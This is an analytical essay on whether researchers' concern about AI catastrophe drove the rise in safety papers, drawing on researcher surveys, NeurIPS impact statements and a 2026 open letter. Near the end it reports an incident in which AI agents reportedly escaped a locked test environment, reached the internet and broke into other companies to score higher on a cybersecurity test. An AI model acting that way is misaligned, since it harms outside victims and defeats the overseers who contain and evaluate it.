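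Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Adjusted for how common such requests are in real conversations, the estimated rates of harmful answers were about 1 per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate or toxicity, a roughly sixfold difference despite similar refusal rates. To measure tail risk, a benchmark would also have to include the size of the harm.

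### Concern as an earlier cause

The five explanations aren't mutually exclusive, because one paper can have several motives. A researcher may worry about catastrophe, study jailbreaks because the experiments are cheap, and mention chatbots in the abstract because reviewers care about them. Evidence that a paper was motivated by products therefore doesn't necessarily rule out concern about catastrophe.

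Concern about catastrophe may also be why companies and funders acted at all. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for founding OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Researchers developed learning from human feedback as a safety technique before it became a standard way to make chatbots useful. Concern also affects research through company safety policies, according to Silva and Oduro, who are critical of this influence. The policies of leading AI companies concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They influence which evaluations get built, and those evaluations affect which research gets funded and published.

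The evidence for the route through human feedback is good, since the technique came before the products. The proceedings contain much less evidence for the route through company policies. Silva and Oduro found only 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations in six years. Companies would also have had reasons to control their chatbots without any fear of catastrophe. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* lists reputation, regulation and usefulness as incentives. It excludes the founders' values because their effect on the choice of research is unclear, and because companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes rise.

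If concern about catastrophe influenced research mainly through companies and funders, a small number of worried people changed what thousands of other researchers study. That wouldn't mean those researchers had come to share the concern.

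## Do researchers' stated views match the counts?

Machine learning researchers' stated concern about catastrophe is older and more widespread than the paper counts suggest. Most conference authors surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave AI at least a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Only about 1% of accepted papers at the time were about safety in the narrow sense, so the low counts didn't mean that researchers were unconcerned. But average concern hadn't risen just before the number of safety papers jumped in 2024, so a broad change in researchers' views probably didn't cause the jump. Survey answers are also an imperfect measure of concern, because giving them takes almost no effort.

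### What conference authors said

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML. Its third survey, in October 2023, added ICLR, two general AI conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which had 738 and 2,778 participants. According to an earlier version of the paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the researchers found working email addresses for 18,459 authors for the 2023 survey, and 15% took part. In a trial with two small groups, offering $50 raised the response rate substantially, so they offered it to everyone.

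Participants had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction). The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, each participant also got one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

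| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The answers to the second and third questions are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is one case of the second. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave higher numbers in both 2022 and 2023. Chance doesn't easily explain the three-point gap between the 2023 means, given how large the groups were. Naming a mechanism may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The answers are good evidence that many researchers don't dismiss the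 possibility of extinction, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish a 5% risk from a 10% one.

People who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more aren't necessarily pessimists. In 2023, 68% of survey participants thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. That 48% can reasonably be described as taking tail risk seriously.

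Support for safety research grew more clearly than fear did. The share of participants who wanted society to give such research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. However, AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, and its examples included interpretability and mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended, so many of the 70% may have had ordinary failures in mind.

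A different team surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes the respondents as optimistic about AI's effect on humanity, and Grace and colleagues report that the respondents' median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 2%. The 5% figure is therefore less constant than it appears from AI Impacts' own three surveys.

### Concern came before the papers

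In October 2023, AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published in 2022, when safety's share at the three main conferences was 1.0% by the Tracker's count. This allows a rough comparison of one group's views with its publications.

About 1,030 participants put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Even if nobody who ignored the survey was worried, the worried share of the 18,459 people contacted would be 5.6%, over five times safety's share of the papers. People and papers are different units, and the survey covered more venues than the Tracker, but the gap is too wide for these differences to explain.

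Answers to another set of questions may help explain why the concern produced so few papers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked participants about a warning, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an advanced AI may carry out a request to the letter even when the person meant something else. 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But participants didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems, so those who thought it important but harder had good reason to write papers about something else.

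In 2023, 55% of participants also attributed concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can think this and still give extinction a 5% chance, but probably won't be eager to join a field associated with those concerns.

If growing worry had caused the jump in safety papers, it should have shown up in the October 2023 survey, which took place between the ICLR and ICML deadlines for 2024, while researchers were producing the papers that nearly tripled safety's share. But the mean chance participants gave to an extremely bad outcome had fallen from 14% in 2022 to 9%, and the share who put it at 10% or more from 48% to 38%. The mean answer to the general extinction question hardly changed, going from 15.7% to 16.2%. Adding new venues to the survey doesn't seem to explain the fall, because participants from NeurIPS and ICML held much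 the same opinions as the rest.

But a small minority could have become much more worried without noticeably affecting these figures. Safety's share of papers rose by less than three percentage points between 2023 and 2024. If 3% of researchers had raised their estimate from 5% to 50%, the median would not have changed and the mean would have risen by only 1.35 points. The surveys are evidence against a general increase in worry, but they can't rule out an increase among the people who wrote the new papers.

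Support for safety research had risen by 2022, well before the number of safety papers did. This support may have helped the number grow later, since a supervisor or reviewer who thinks safety deserves more attention is less likely to object when a student proposes a project on jailbreaks.

### Who answers, and what they mean by 5%

With a response rate of 15%, the survey alone shows only that between 5.6% and 91% of the people invited would put the risk at 10% or more. The low end assumes that none of the people who didn't answer would have put it that high, and the high end assumes that all of them would have. Any narrower claim relies on evidence that participants resemble the people who didn't answer.

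AI Impacts has some evidence on whether worried researchers were more likely to answer its survey. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the final page, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts that specialists in AI safety are probably more likely to take part. But only 10.3% of participants reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%, as the whole group.

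This is convincing evidence that activists didn't create the result. But some of these people couldn't remember ever having thought about the question, so the number they gave on the spot, for $50, may not reflect a belief that would influence their choice of research.

Selection could also make surveys understate concern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. In 2023, people whose first degree was from Asia were less likely than average to respond but tended to give higher estimates of extinction risk, so their lower response rate would have slightly reduced the overall figure.

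Surveys by other teams suggest that the concern isn't just a result of AI Impacts' methods. In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, summarised by Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target group took part, a far lower response rate than in the AI Impacts surveys.

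The wording of a survey question affects the results at least as much as who responds. In 2023, participants' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, which describes nearly the same event, the date moved to 2116.

Very small probabilities are even harder to estimate. In a study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that somebody who believes the chance is one in a million would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. Both points are reasonable, but giving conference authors the version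 with examples would be a more direct test, and nobody has done that.

It is also unclear which disaster participants had in mind. The survey questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and AI Impacts acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability participants gave. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes many headlines in January 2024 about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The ambiguity matters less for a study of catastrophic failure, because a lasting loss of human control would count too.

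The 2023 survey also asked about 11 possible scenarios, which included both catastrophes and more familiar harms. The most common worry was the spread of false information, which 86% of respondents considered a substantial or extreme concern. For dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, the figure was 73%. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may worry people because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. The answers therefore don't measure concern about tail risk separately from concern about everyday harm.

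### Newer surveys ask different people

The published AI Impacts results predate most of the growth in safety papers. Grace ran another survey in 2024, but in late 2025 the *FAQ* still listed its results as "coming soon". Those results would show whether authors became more worried as the share of safety papers rose.

More recent surveys have mostly covered other groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 international experts, in which panelists answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views. Their answers may be more considered than responses to an email survey, but the panel isn't a sample of the people who publish at NeurIPS.

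The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters.

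An event that forecasters consider more likely than not isn't a tail risk, and 50 deaths is far short of most definitions of catastrophe. In the 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, estimates for human extinction from AI by 2100 were much lower, with a median of 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. A person could consistently expect an event that kills 50 people and consider extinction very unlikely, so a survey result means little unless the size of the harm is specified.

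Opinion on the speed of development may have shifted further. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of participants preferred slower progress over the next five years and 38% preferred faster. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 question was about the general pace of progress and had no option to stop.

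Different groups can respond very differently to the same wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares polls on the 2023 statement that ranked extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates the following year.

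### A statement that every author had to write

In 2020 NeurIPS required every submission to include a statement of the work's broader impact, which avoids the problem of who chooses to respond. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), authors had to discuss both positive and negative outcomes, and the statement didn't count towards the page limit. The guidance was limited but included a note for theorists who foresaw no effect on society.

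The same paper analyses 300 of the statements. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) provides a dataset of all 1,898 and summarises the smaller analysis. Authors wrote about privacy, jobs, the environment, efficiency and robustness, among other subjects. The analysis also recorded whether they described effects as good or bad, how specific they were and how certain they sounded. None of these categories distinguishes catastrophes from minor harms, so a negative, specific and confident statement could be about slightly worse film recommendations.

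A sample of 300 is also small for finding rare answers. If 1% of the 1,898 statements mentioned a catastrophic harm, a random sample of 300 would typically contain about three of them, with about a 5% chance of containing none (0.99^300). The full set would contain about 19. Somebody could read all the statements and record how severe each harm was and whether the authors thought it might happen by accident.

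Even that count would be a poor measure of worry. Authors had to describe the consequences of their own paper, not of AI in general. A researcher who fears losing control of AI has no reason to mention that in a paper proving a theorem about sampling. The requirement can also lead the count to overstate worry, since authors who must name a negative outcome may mention one that has never worried them.

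### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about AI that automates AI research. It warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The letter had 1,171 signatures at one early count. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by August 2. The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

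These signatures are stronger evidence of concern than an anonymous survey in one respect, because people signed under their own names and most listed their employer. But signing is easier when the head of the company has already signed, and some employees may have worried that colleagues would notice if their names were missing.

The signatories asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, so someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely could sign as a precaution. They also expressed different worries in their personal comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, feared that efforts to prevent misuse and misalignment might not keep up with development. Laura Weidinger of Google wanted assurances about governance, safety and the public interest. Christian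 Ryan of Anthropic wrote about liberty in the free world and prosperity for everyone.

The timing probably helped attract signatures. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies in an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The incident came too late to influence any paper in the 2026 proceedings of ICLR or ICML.

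Only employees of frontier companies could sign the letter, and the signatories included executives who work on strategy or public policy, so they aren't a sample of conference authors. Nobody knows how many people saw the letter and declined to sign, so we can't calculate a response rate. Company employees may also have commercial reasons to want rules that bind their competitors. Some signatories publish at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had authors on at most a tenth of the Tracker's safety papers. The letter is therefore little help in judging what the researchers who wrote the rest think.
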